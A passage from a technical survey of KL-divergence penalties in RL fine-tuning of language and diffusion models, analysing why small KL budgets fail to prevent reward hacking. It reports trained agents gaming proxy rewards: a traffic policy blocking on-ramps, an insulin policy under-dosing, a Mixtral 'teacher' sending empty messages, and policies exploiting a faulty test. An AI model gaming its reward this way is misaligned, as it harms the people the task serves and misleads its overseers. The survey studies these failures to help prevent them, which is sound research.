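Zhang and Ba found a clearer advantage for the forward KL. In their top-k version, it averaged 42.3 percent on the search tasks, compared with 36.4 percent for the reverse KL. The forward KL also kept the policy's outputs more varied for most of training. When they added a term that moves probability from the most likely tokens to the others, the reverse KL reached 42.5 percent, so the reverse KL's earlier disadvantage seems to have come from a loss of variety.

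These results show that a forward-KL penalty can support good training, but they don't show that it keeps a model close to its starting point. Zhang and colleagues periodically replaced the reference with the current policy, and Zhang and Ba's reference followed the policy throughout. Both penalties therefore limited only recent change.

A developer who penalizes the forward KL also has to measure it. The average of k3 on fresh samples estimates the reverse KL, regardless of k3's gradient, so a training chart of k3 tracks a different divergence from the one being penalized. In the example where a rare output's probability rises from 0.001 to 0.55, the forward KL is 0.78 nats, but the chart would show 3.08.

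## Reward hacking under a small KL divergence

A policy can hack its reward within a small limit on KL(policy ‖ reference), even if training enforces the limit exactly. The limit restricts how often the policy gives responses that are rare under the reference policy, but not how badly the proxy reward misjudges those responses.

### A rare response, 1 percent of the time

Suppose a policy behaves like the reference policy 99 percent of the time. The other 1 percent of the time, it gives one particular response whose reference probability is e⁻⁵⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻²². Its KL is

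0.01 · log(0.01 / e⁻⁵⁰) + 0.99 · log 0.99 = 0.454 − 0.010 = 0.444 nats.

The rare response has a log-ratio of 45.4, but its weight in the average is only 1 percent. Making the response a million times rarer under the reference would add just 0.14 nats to the KL divergence.

A probability of e⁻⁵⁰ is ordinary for one exact text. A 50-token text has this probability if the model gives each token a probability of 1/e. But many texts can express the same behaviour, and a policy can spread its 1 percent over all of them. The KL divergence then depends on their combined reference probability, which may be much larger than e⁻⁵⁰.

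For comparison, best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) derives upper bounds on the divergence of best-of-n sampling from the reference policy, and the table gives these bounds for n = 3.

| Measure | The 1 percent policy | Best-of-3 |
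|---|---|---|
| KL(policy ‖ reference) | 0.444 | at most 0.432 |
| KL(reference ‖ policy) | 0.010 | at most 0.901 |
| Total variation | 0.01 | at most 0.385 |
| Chi-squared | 5 × 10¹⁷ | at most 0.8 |
| Largest probability ratio | 5 × 10¹⁹ | at most 3 |

As with the rare output in the first section, the reverse KL is nearly the same for the two policies, while chi-squared differs enormously. The forward KL and total variation make the 1 percent policy look safer.

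### How chi-squared limits the harm

Let e(y) be the error in the reward of response y, meaning its proxy reward minus its true reward. Under the reference policy, the error has mean ē and standard deviation σ. Let w(y) be the probability of y under the policy divided by its probability under the reference. Since w averages 1 under the reference policy, the change in mean error when the policy replaces the reference is

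E[ (w − 1) · (e − ē) ], with responses from the reference policy.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-squares. The root-mean-square of w − 1 is the square root of chi-squared, by definition, and that of e − ē is σ. Therefore

gain in true reward ≥ gain in proxy reward − σ · √χ².

For best-of-3, the proxy can overstate the gain by at most 0.89σ. For the 1 percent policy, the limit is about 700 million σ.

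The inequality is tight for the second figure. Suppose the proxy is correct everywhere except on the rare response, which it overrates by an amount B. Then σ is only B · e⁻²⁵, the mean error rises by 0.01 · B, and the two sides are equal. A developer who checked the proxy on samples from the reference policy would almost certainly miss this error, because the response appears about once in 5 × 10²¹ samples.

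### What a KL limit gives

If the error is bounded, a KL limit does limit the harm, because Pinsker's inequality bounds the rise in mean error just as it bounded the fall in mean reward after an update. When the error has a range of 1 and the KL divergence is 0.444 nats, the mean error rises by at most 0.47. For the 1 percent policy, it rises by at most 0.01.

Many learned reward models have no upper limit on their scores, so their errors may be unbounded. A bound then depends on how quickly large errors become rare. The formula for the penalized objective in the section on the KL penalty implies that, for every β above zero,

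change in mean error ≤ β · KL + β · log E[ exp((e − ē)/β) ], with responses from the reference policy.

If the errors are sub-Gaussian, meaning their tails are no thicker than those of a bell curve with standard deviation s, the logarithm is at most s²/(2β²). The best choice of β then gives a bound of s · √(2 · KL), which is 0.94s at 0.444 nats. Mroueh proves the same bound for the gain in the reward itself.

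The next table shows the largest error that a response of probability e⁻⁵⁰ could have under three kinds of tail, and how far the 1 percent policy could then raise the mean error. The KL is 0.444 nats in every row.

| Probability of an error above x | Largest error at e⁻⁵⁰ | Rise in mean error |
|---|---|---|
| exp(−x²/2), a bell curve | 10 | 0.1 |
| exp(−x), an exponential | 50 | 0.5 |
| x⁻³, a power law | 17 million | 173,000 |

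### Heavy-tailed errors

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential, as a power law does. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, the expectation in the bound above is infinite for every β, so the bound doesn't limit the mean proxy reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that no such limit exists in this case, because a policy can have an arbitrarily high mean proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy.

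Their construction picks a threshold t and raises the total probability of responses with rewards above t to c/t. Among those responses, and among the rest, relative probabilities stay the same. The mean reward rises by roughly c or more, because a share c/t of the responses now earns at least t. If q is the reference probability of a reward above t, the KL is about

(c/t) · log( c / (t · q) ).

With the power-law tail and a gain of c = 10, the KL is about 0.0003 nats at t = 1 million and 0.0000004 nats at t = 1 billion. With the exponential tail, log(1/q) equals t, so the KL for the same gain is about 10 nats however large t is.

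If true utility is light-tailed, the inequality in the previous section implies that its mean must return to the reference level as the KL divergence goes to zero. The proxy reward can therefore grow without bound while true utility gains nothing, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart. (Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) Tightening the KL limit doesn't exclude these policies, because a policy can always meet the tighter limit by hacking less often but more extremely.

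The result is different when the errors are light-tailed and independent of true utility. The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each reference probability by exp(reward/β), then normalizes. When the reward is utility plus an independent error, this factor is the product of a utility term and an error term, so utility shifts as it would if the proxy had no error. If utility and error are both normally distributed with standard deviation 1, half of the gain in reward is a gain in utility at every β. Mean utility and mean error each rise by 1 at β = 1, where the KL divergence is 1 nat, and by 2 at β = 0.5, where it is 4 nats.

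Kwa and colleagues state that, for light tails in general, mean utility then grows without limit as β goes to zero, but their argument needs tails thinner than every exponential. If the error has the exponential tail in the table and utility follows a standard normal distribution, mean error already grows without limit as β falls to 1, while mean utility rises by only 1.

Independence matters as much as the tails, and a proxy that is right on average at every level of quality doesn't guarantee it. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which utility follows a standard bell curve. The proxy is exact except when utility lies between −1 and 1, where it has an error with mean zero and standard deviation 2. A developer who accepts only responses with very high proxy rewards then gets almost nothing but responses from the noisy middle. However high the threshold, mean utility can't go far beyond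 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but a higher threshold favours the noisy responses with utility close to 1.)

### Tests on two reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested which case applies in practice on two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each model, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts generated by a Llama 7B chat model. The scores looked light-tailed, close to a bell curve, except for Starling's scores on random tokens, which were ambiguous.

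Sampling gives little information about the extreme tail, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling scores highly. The best sequence had a probability of about e⁻¹³⁴⁰ under the chat model. A policy that produced it 1 percent of the time would have a KL of 13.35 nats and would gain less than 0.03 in mean reward. Selecting the chat model's best-scoring responses would gain far more for the same KL.

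These tests make catastrophic Goodhart look unlikely for the two models. But they measured only the reward, and a light-tailed reward only suggests a light-tailed error. The search also covered a tiny part of the space of possible texts. Future rewards may be heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent whose reward is its profit, since financial returns are heavy-tailed. Clipping the reward would remove the heavy tail, but the agent would then treat a ruinous loss the same as a large one.

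### Small changes in actions, large changes in states

For an agent that acts over many steps, the KL divergence usually compares the two policies' choices in each state. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue that the comparison should also cover the states the policies reach.

Here, a proxy is a reward that has a correlation r > 0 with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. In a traffic simulator, for example, average speed is a good proxy for short commutes as long as cars drive the way people do. A policy trained to maximize average speed used its cars to block the on-ramps. Traffic on the highway sped up, but the drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely.

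Small differences in actions can accumulate into a large difference in states. In a simulator of diabetes treatment, the proxy reward included the cost of insulin, and the trained policy gave slightly less insulin at each step. Its actions stayed close to those of the reference policy, but patients' glucose levels moved far outside the healthy range.

In a simplified version of the example in one of their proofs, a system starts in a good state and can slip permanently into a bad one. At each step, the probability of this is 0.01 under the reference policy and 0.02 under the new policy. The KL between their choices is only 0.004 nats per step, but with a discount factor of 0.99, the discounted share of time in the bad state rises from 50 to 66 percent. As the steps become finer and the discount factor approaches 1, the KL per step goes to zero, but the increase in time spent in the bad state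 remains.

Laidlaw and colleagues conclude that no penalty on the average divergence between actions can guarantee an improvement over the reference policy. The total over an episode is more informative than the average. In this example the total is about 0.2 nats and stays near that as the steps become finer. It also bounds the KL divergence between the two policies' state distributions at any step, by the data processing inequality.

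The remedy they propose is to penalize the chi-squared divergence between occupancy measures. An occupancy measure is the distribution of states and actions that a policy visits, with later steps discounted. To get a guarantee, they rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. They then apply the Cauchy–Schwarz argument to the proxy minus r times the true reward, which has variance 1 − r². The result, in standard deviations, is

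true gain ≥ (1/r) · ( proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²) ).

If the proxy is normally distributed, best-of-3 sampling raises it by 0.85 standard deviations. For that increase, the bound guarantees a true gain of 0.14 when r = 0.5 but no gain when r = 0.3. Laidlaw and colleagues also construct cases in which a better policy exists but the bound isn't positive for any policy.

They tested the penalties in five environments. The table gives the median true reward over five runs with the best penalty coefficient, where higher is better. Traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

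| Penalty | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Gridworld | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 | 9.16 |
| (Reference policy itself) | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 | 16.37 |
| KL, actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared, actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 | 16.94 |
| KL, states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 | as above |
| Chi-squared, states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 | as above |

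In the glucose task, nearly all of the improvement came from comparing states as well as actions, and the choice between KL and chi-squared made little difference. Chi-squared helped much more in the gridworld. In single-turn chat, comparing states adds nothing to comparing actions, because the whole response is one action and the policy doesn't influence which prompts it receives. Chi-squared beat KL there by 0.13, which is less than the spread of 0.27 between the KL runs. Chi-squared preference optimization applies the same divergence to training on fixed preference data.

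Laidlaw and colleagues chose each coefficient using the true reward, which a developer would not have. They also needed a surrogate of their own, because nobody can compute an occupancy measure exactly. They trained a second network, a discriminator, to tell the two policies' states and actions apart, and derived the ratios from its output.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, found that this discriminator received too few updates to estimate ratios accurately. The trained policy still visited states and actions that the reference policy never did, which makes the true chi-squared divergence infinite. Training the discriminator more greatly reduced these visits. In the pandemic and glucose tasks, the discriminator detected no such visits, but Liu and colleagues caution that it may have missed rare ones.

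Liu and colleagues also computed the exact worst case over all true rewards with correlation r. In standard deviations, the guaranteed gain is

r · (proxy gain) − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − (proxy gain)²).

In the best-of-3 example with r = 0.5, this raises the guarantee from 0.14 to 0.17. Policies trained on this objective had better worst-case rewards than those trained with the earlier method. The developer still has to supply r, which depends on the unknown true reward.

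### Closeness to a learned model of trusted behaviour

The guarantees so far assume that the reference policy is trustworthy. In practice, the reference is usually a model trained to imitate people, and the developer wants the new policy to be close to the people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a policy can be close to the model without being close to the people it imitates.

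Suppose trusted people never take some action, and a model of them gives that action a probability of 0.001. The model predicts them very well, since KL(people ‖ model) is only 0.001 nats. A policy identical to the model has zero KL divergence from the model but infinite KL divergence from the people.

A careful predictor has to keep such probabilities above zero, because it can't rule out behaviour in situations it has never seen. Cohen and colleagues study an idealized predictor that averages over all computable models of the data and gives simpler ones more weight. If a model m has weight v in this average, the average gives every response at least v times the probability that m gives it. The KL from m to the average is therefore at most log(1/v), however long the episode is.

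Suppose a model behaves like the people until some simple event first occurs, then maximizes reward. Its predictions match the ordinary model's before the event, so data from that period cannot lower its weight relative to the ordinary model's. If its description needs 100 extra bits, its weight is at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the ordinary model's. A policy can then wait for the event and switch to near-optimal reward-seeking with a total KL divergence of about 69 nats. More training data helps extremely slowly, because there are always simple events that have not yet happened.

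No real system runs this idealized predictor, so Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on the language model Mixtral. The trained agent played a teacher, Mixtral played the student, and the reward was the positive sentiment of the student's replies. A fixed penalty per token failed because either the agent found a high-reward strategy that made the penalty negligible, or the penalty was so large that the agent learned nothing. They therefore built a policy that can't exceed a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats per 256-token episode.

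The agents, acting as the teacher, learned to send empty messages. These tend to draw empty replies, which the sentiment model scores as neutral, at 0.5. The first few empty messages accounted for most of the KL divergence. After that, Mixtral also predicted more empty messages, so continuing added almost no divergence. With a 20-nat KL budget, the agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. GPT-3.5 judged the untrained model the better teacher in 85 percent of comparisons with the 10-nat agents and 89 percent with the 20-nat agents.

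A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher keeps answering with silence in even that share of the conversations in the training data. They infer that the agent diverged more from the people than from the model, though they could not measure this. Longer episodes with the same total budget had a lower KL per token, but silence was at least as frequent. The total KL is therefore what matters, as in the example of the system that slips into a bad state.

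Limiting total variation instead of KL would be worse, because a total variation of 0.01 lets a policy put 1 percent of its probability on something the reference policy never does, which any finite KL limit forbids. Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the reference policy with a pessimistic imitator of people. It gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of those people gives it, and asks for help with the remaining probability. If the true model is among the plausible ones, a policy's KL from the imitator is at least as large as its KL from the people, so limiting the first also limits the second. Nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator for a language model.

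### Measured curves of overoptimization

In 2022, before most of this theory, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true reward changes as a policy moves away from its starting point. Human judgements were too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters supplied the "gold" reward. They trained smaller proxies on its judgements and optimized against them, using either best-of-n sampling or PPO. With d as the square root of KL(policy ‖ initial policy), these formulas fitted the gain in gold reward:

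- best-of-n: d · (α − β · d),
- reinforcement learning: d · (α − β · log d).

Here α and β are fitted constants, and β is not the penalty coefficient. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at four times the KL of its peak. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL of its peak. Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trial, but the best-of-n formula, fitted to data up to n = 1,000, correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

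Adding a KL penalty to the reinforcement learning raised the proxy reward at a given KL but didn't measurably raise the gold reward. The penalty stopped the policy earlier on the same gold-reward curve, much as ending the run sooner would. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. They also note that a small, well-targeted change could substantially alter a model's behaviour within a small KL budget, as the 1 percent policy does.

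*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for the reinforcement-learning curves also fits methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model. Correcting for response length did not remove the decline. Gao and colleagues had seen proxy rewards grow roughly in proportion to √KL. Mroueh's bound gives a reason, since no algorithm can raise a reward by more than s · √(2 · KL) if that reward is sub-Gaussian under the reference policy.

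The fall in gold reward seems to conflict with Kwa and colleagues' result that light-tailed, independent errors don't cause such a fall. They suspect that the errors are not independent, so that whatever earns a response an undeserved high score also tends to make it worse. They also mention that the reward models in the 2022 experiments may have had heavy-tailed errors.

### The KL of best-of-n sampling

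Gao and colleagues did not measure the KL for best-of-n. Like many others, they calculated it as

log n − (n − 1)/n.

We can derive this by ranking each response by u, the share of reference responses that score no higher. If no two responses tie, u is uniform between 0 and 1 under the reference policy. For the best of n responses, u has density n · uⁿ⁻¹, so the KL is the average of log n + (n − 1) · log u over that density. The average of log u is −1/n, so the KL is log n − (n − 1)/n.

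Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024) that when the number of possible responses is finite, the formula gives an upper bound on the KL divergence, not its exact value. Suppose the reference policy gives two responses equal probability and one has a higher reward. The KL can't exceed log 2, or 0.693 nats, however large n is, but the formula gives 5.91 nats at n = 1,000.

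The formula is nearly exact when n draws are unlikely to contain the same response twice. Beirami and colleagues bound the gap between the formula and the true KL by 2n(n − 1) · δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely response. For n = 1,000, this guarantees a gap below 0.1 nats if δ is under 5 × 10⁻⁸. Long free-form answers may meet this condition, but short answers generally won't. The formula can only overstate the KL, so correcting it would strengthen Gao and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n for a similar gain.

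### Does KL work in practice?

The main reply to these results is that KL penalties do prevent much reward hacking. In the chat experiment by Laidlaw and colleagues, training without a penalty cut the true reward from 16.37 to 9.16, while training with a KL penalty raised it to 16.81. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, accept that training on a flawed reward with a KL penalty can produce a good language model, provided the reference policy is already good enough.

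There is also reason to expect training to miss the worst policies that a KL limit permits, because reinforcement learning reinforces only the responses it samples, and it will not sample one with probability e⁻⁵⁰. This protection fails when intermediate steps also earn reward. In the Mixtral experiment, each silence made the next one more likely, and the agents learned a strategy that the untrained model would rarely have followed.

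Practical evidence supports using KL penalties with particular rewards, reference policies and training methods, but a small KL divergence doesn't guarantee that a policy won't hack its reward. At 10 nats, the budget of the more restricted Mixtral agents, Pinsker's inequality gives no limit on how often a policy hacks, and the sub-Gaussian bound allows the mean error to rise by 4.5s.

Chi-squared protects more against behaviour that is almost absent from the reference policy, but little against hacks that are already common. Suppose the reference policy exploits a faulty test in 5 percent of its responses and training raises this to 50 percent. The KL is 0.83 nats and chi-squared is 4.3, and neither value would stand out. If the proxy overrates each such response by 1, the mean error rises by 0.45, the most the chi-squared bound allows.

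A developer can also correct the reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ask people to compare the behaviour of a policy trained on the proxy reward with a reference policy's behaviour, then learn a correction that mainly lowers the reward where the proxy is too high. Their method uses the reference policy only for comparison, so it can work even when that policy is too poor to be worth staying close to.

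## Per-step KL penalties in diffusion and flow models

A diffusion model generates an image by removing noise step by step. It starts with an image of pure random noise, x_T. At each step, a neural network computes the mean of a Gaussian distribution over slightly cleaner images, and the model draws the next image from that distribution. After T steps, it has the finished image, x₀. Flow models are closely related, but they learn a velocity, the rate at which each part of the image should change, and normally follow it without adding new noise.

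Reinforcement learning treats each denoising step as an action and rewards the finished image. Unlike a language model's response, a finished image doesn't record the steps that led to it. Its probability is an intractable integral over every sequence of noisy images that could have produced it. *Step-level Denoising-time Diffusion Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Zhang, Wang and Zou, 2026) points out that developers therefore usually replace the KL between finished images with a sum of KLs between single steps.

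### The path KL bound

*DPOK* (Fan, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) used such a penalty to fine-tune the image generator Stable Diffusion. The intended constraint is on KL(policy ‖ reference) between finished images, but the method penalizes the path KL, which compares whole denoising trajectories and is an upper bound on the KL between finished images.

1. Discarding information cannot raise KL, so the KL between finished images is at most the KL between trajectories.
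2. By the chain rule, the path KL is the KL between the starting distributions plus the expected sum of the per-step KLs. Both models start from the same random noise, so the first part is zero.
3. At each step, the two models draw from Gaussians with the same variance σ² and different means, μ and μ_ref. The log-ratio of their densities at a point x is (|x − μ_ref|² − |x − μ|²) / (2σ²). When x comes from the policy, its average squared distance from μ_ref exceeds that from μ by exactly |μ − μ_ref|².

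The result is

KL(finished images) ≤ E[ Σ |μ − μ_ref|² / (2σ²) ], with noisy images from the policy.

*Stochastic Control for Fine-tuning Diffusion Models* (Han, Razaviyayn and Xu, 2024) proves the Gaussian formula and allows a different penalty coefficient at each step. If the smallest coefficient is positive, dividing the weighted sum by it still gives an upper bound.

The per-step KL formula avoids some of the problems of token-level penalties. Running both networks on the same noisy image gives the step's KL exactly. Swapping the two models doesn't change this value, so the direction of the KL only determines which model's trajectories to average over.

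As with token-level penalties, the gradient still omits each step's effect on the divergence of later steps. Fan and colleagues leave out this term to save computation and report that the shortened gradient works well in practice.

### A large path KL with identical outputs

The bound can be very loose. Suppose an "image" is a single number and denoising takes one step. The starting noise x₁ is a standard normal variable, and the added noise has variance 0.19. The two models are

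- reference: x₀ = 0.9 · x₁ + noise,
- tuned model: x₀ = −0.9 · x₁ + noise.

Both outputs are normal with mean 0 and variance 0.81 + 0.19 = 1, so the KL between their distributions is zero. The tuned model has only changed which starting noise leads to which output. But for a given x₁, the means differ by 1.8 · x₁, so the path KL, averaged over x₁, is 3.24 / 0.38, or 8.5 nats.

We can find the exact slack by applying the chain rule in the opposite order, starting from the finished image. The path KL equals the KL between finished images plus the expected KL between the two models' distributions over the earlier noisy images, given the finished one. The second term is the slack, and in the example it accounts for all 8.5 nats.

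A cap on the path KL also limits the KL between finished images, but it can rule out changes that no user could detect. Like any limit on reverse KL, it still allows rare outputs that exploit the reward.

### A fixed start changes the best policy

Penalizing the path KL also changes the optimal policy. The intended optimum multiplies each image's reference probability by exp(reward/β) and divides by a single constant. Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Adjoint Matching* that the path KL penalty generally leads to a different optimum when the distribution of starting noise is fixed, a difference they call the initial value function bias.

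Training can't make any starting noise more common, so the policy has to be optimized separately for each start s. The best policy multiplies the reference's probability of each image from s by exp(reward/β) and divides by Z(s), the average of exp(reward/β) over the images that the reference makes from s. Z(s) is large for starts from which the reference already tends to earn a high reward, so images from those starts gain less than they should.

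The earlier toy problem illustrates the effect. Image A has a reward of 1, image B has a reward of 0, β is 0.455, and the reference model produces each half the time, so the intended optimum is 90 percent A. Now suppose there are two equally likely starting points.

| Reference's chance of A from each start | A after tuning, from each start | A after tuning, overall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.90 and 0.90 | 0.90 |
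| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.99 and 0.50 | 0.74 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 0.50 |

In the middle row, the path KL is 0.289 nats, but the KL between finished images is only 0.124 nats, so the penalty overstates the change in the images by more than a factor of two.

A lower β would raise the share of A, but it wouldn't remove the bias. Suppose the two starts lead to different versions of A, both with a reward of 1. The intended optimum makes each version 1.8 times as common. In the middle row, the version from the promising start becomes only 1.1 times as common and the other becomes 5 times as common, so their relative probabilities change even though their rewards are equal.

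The last row is the case with no added noise, where the starting point determines the image. The per-step formula then divides by zero, so any change to a trajectory gives an infinite KL. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning in this way has no effect. This case matters in practice because flow models, and diffusion models with the popular DDIM sampler, usually generate images without added noise.

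### Memoryless noise and its cost

The bias disappears if the finished image is independent of the starting noise, as in the first row of the table. Z(s) is then the same for every starting noise, so it serves as the single constant the intended optimum requires.

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues achieve this by choosing how much noise to add during fine-tuning. A pretrained flow model can run with any amount of added noise and still produce the same distribution of images, provided the sampler adjusts the velocity to compensate. For a standard flow model, with t running from 1 at pure noise to 0 at the finished image, their memoryless schedule adds noise with variance 2t/(1 − t) per unit of time. The variance is infinite at the start, which erases all trace of the starting noise, and falls to zero at the end.

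Other schedules can also make the image independent of the start, but this is provably the only one that lets a developer fine-tune with it, then generate images with a different amount of noise, or none, and still obtain the intended distribution. *A Unified Perspective on Fine-Tuning and Sampling with Diffusion and Flow Models* (Domingo-Enrich, Du and Albergo, 2026) repeats this result. The guarantee assumes that training reaches the optimum.

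The large early noise causes problems in practice. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) applies GRPO to flow models and adds noise so that the model can explore. The noise variance is 0.49 · t/(1 − t), about a quarter of the memoryless value, which corresponds to a scale factor of 0.7 rather than 1.41. In a test of different noise levels, raising the factor from 0.7 to 1.0 brought no benefit, and adding still more noise ruined the images and made training fail.

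In *Improved Techniques for Fine-Tuning Flow Models via Adjoint Matching*, Guo, Sheng and colleagues (2026) remove the noise altogether and penalize the size of the change in velocity. They acknowledge that this no longer produces exactly the intended distribution, but report much faster convergence.

The comparison between versions with and without noise used SiT-XL/2, a model that generates images of a given class. The model was trained on HPSv2, a learned score of human preference, which started at 0.183.

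| Steps used in the training loss | HPSv2 with noise | HPSv2 without noise |
|---|---|---|
| All 50 | 0.279 | 0.290 |
| Last 10 | 0.319 | 0.316 |

Removing the noise helped in runs that used all the steps, but not in runs that used only the last ten. The number of steps had a larger effect than the noise. HPSv2 was also the training reward, so these figures don't indicate how close the model stayed to the original.

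Guo and colleagues measured closeness to the original model on a larger model, FLUX.2-Klein. One noise-free version penalized the sixth power of the change in velocity and used only the last step. It reached an HPSv2 of 0.470 and a coverage of 0.139, where coverage measures how well the tuned model still represents the original's outputs. ReFL, which follows the reward's gradient directly, reached almost the same HPSv2, 0.466, but a coverage of 0.047. A penalty can therefore help preserve variety without being a KL or an upper bound on one, although the two methods also differ in other ways.

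### Learning the starting distribution

Another way to remove the bias is to let training change the starting noise. *Fine-Tuning of Continuous-Time Diffusion Models as Entropy-Regularized Control* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) first trains a network to predict the reward from the starting noise. It then trains a second diffusion process to generate starting noise with higher predicted reward more often, and finally fine-tunes the original model from those starts. The penalty covers changes to both the starting distribution and the denoising steps.

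They prove that the exact solution has the intended distribution of finished outputs. It also preserves what they call bridges, meaning that the noisy versions leading to a given finished output have the same distribution as under the reference. This is exactly the condition under which the path KL equals the KL between finished outputs. However, the method doesn't suit models that run without noise. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues also object that it only moves the problem to the starting distribution and requires an extra model.

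Uehara and colleagues tested the method on a task with a known true reward: generating eight-letter DNA sequences that bind to a human protein. Each method optimized a learned proxy for binding strength.

| Method | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| No KL penalty | 1.0 | 0.76 |
| No KL penalty, only the last fifth of the steps tuned | 1.0 | 0.78 |
| PPO with a KL penalty | 0.987 | 0.84 |
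| Learned start with a KL penalty | 0.989 | 0.88 |

The unpenalized model earned the highest proxy reward by generating the same sequence every time. Both penalized methods gave up about 1 percent of the proxy reward and gained much more true reward. Restricting the changes to the last steps was a poor substitute for a penalty.

The difference between 0.84 and 0.88 doesn't isolate the effect of the learned start, because PPO learns only from the reward's value, while Uehara and colleagues' method also uses its gradient. With a weaker penalty, both methods had a proxy reward of 0.98, but the path KL was 110 for PPO and 82 for the method with the learned start. The difference may therefore simply reflect that Uehara and colleagues' method found a policy closer to the reference at the same reward.

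These path KLs are probably much larger than the KL over the sequences themselves. If the pretrained model generated all 65,536 eight-letter DNA sequences equally often, no distribution over them could have a KL from it above 11.1 nats. The comparison is rough, because the pretrained model need not be uniform and the diffusion process works with continuous values. But it suggests that the slack in the sign-flip example also arises in real training.

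### When training and deployment differ

The bound applies to the sampling procedure used to compute the path KL. Many flow models add noise during training and run without it afterwards, so the bound doesn't automatically apply to sampling without noise.

The one-number reference from earlier is x₀ = 0.9 · x₁ + noise. If the tuned model ignores the starting value x₁, so that x₀ is the noise alone, the path KL is 0.81 / 0.38, or 2.1 nats, and the KL between the outputs is 0.43 nats. If deployment then leaves out the noise, the reference still gives varied outputs but the tuned model always gives 0, so the KL between their outputs is infinite. Real noise-free samplers also adjust the velocity, so they wouldn't behave exactly like this, but the example shows how added noise can hide a loss of variety.

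The theorem about the memoryless schedule covers the switch to noise-free sampling only for a fully trained model. Flow-GRPO uses a different schedule, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Flow-GRPO also trains with 10 denoising steps and evaluates with 40. With only 10 noisy steps, the pretrained model's images have blurred details and shifted colours. The training penalty therefore compares two low-quality samplers and doesn't bound the difference between the 40-step versions.

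The noise schedule also determines how strongly the penalty restrains each step. In Flow-GRPO, the penalty for a given change in velocity is proportional to (1 − t)/t, so it is 81 times as large at t = 0.1, near the finished image, as at t = 0.9, near pure noise. Early changes are penalized less because the added noise partly masks them, which doesn't happen with a noise-free sampler.

Penalizing some of the steps gives an upper bound only if the others stay unchanged. Otherwise, a single unpenalized step could replace the image. Guo and colleagues' truncated method computes its loss only on the last steps, but the same network performs all of them. Training it on the last ten steps can therefore change the first forty, and the loss would not measure that change.

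The noisy images must also come from the policy being trained. Zhang and colleagues propose a step-level objective that takes them from a fixed dataset and, like TRPO, scores each step by its advantage under the pretrained model. This makes the optimum easy to compute, and they prove that their method for combining several tuned models solves the objective exactly. But the objective is itself a surrogate whose penalty doesn't bound the KL between finished images, because the tuned model may reach noisy images that aren't in the dataset.

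### Tests with and without the penalty

Fan and colleagues tested their penalty on a single prompt, "A green colored rabbit". With the penalty, the model scored well on both its training reward and a separate measure of aesthetic quality. Without it, some images had over-saturated colours and unnatural shapes. The scores were averages over only 50 images per model.

Flow-GRPO provides a larger test. Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on three tasks: arranging objects as a prompt describes (the GenEval benchmark), writing a given text in the image, and scoring well on PickScore, a learned model of human preference. They then used a separate set of prompts to measure image quality with an aesthetic score and DeQA, which detects distortions and other visual defects. Their third metric was ImageReward, a preference score that also reflects how well the image matches the prompt.

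| Training | Task score | Aesthetic | DeQA | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 5.39 | 4.07 | 0.87 |
| GenEval, no KL | 0.95 | 4.93 | 2.77 | 0.44 |
| GenEval, with KL | 0.95 | 5.25 | 4.01 | 1.03 |
| Text, no KL | 0.93 | 5.13 | 3.66 | 0.58 |
| Text, with KL | 0.92 | 5.32 | 4.06 | 0.95 |
| PickScore, no KL | 23.41 | 6.15 | 4.16 | 1.24 |
| PickScore, with KL | 23.31 | 5.92 | 4.22 | 1.28 |

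The original model scored 0.63 on GenEval and 0.59 on the text task. On both tasks, the penalty preserved nearly all of the gain and prevented most of the loss in quality. The aesthetic score after GenEval training was still slightly below the original model's.

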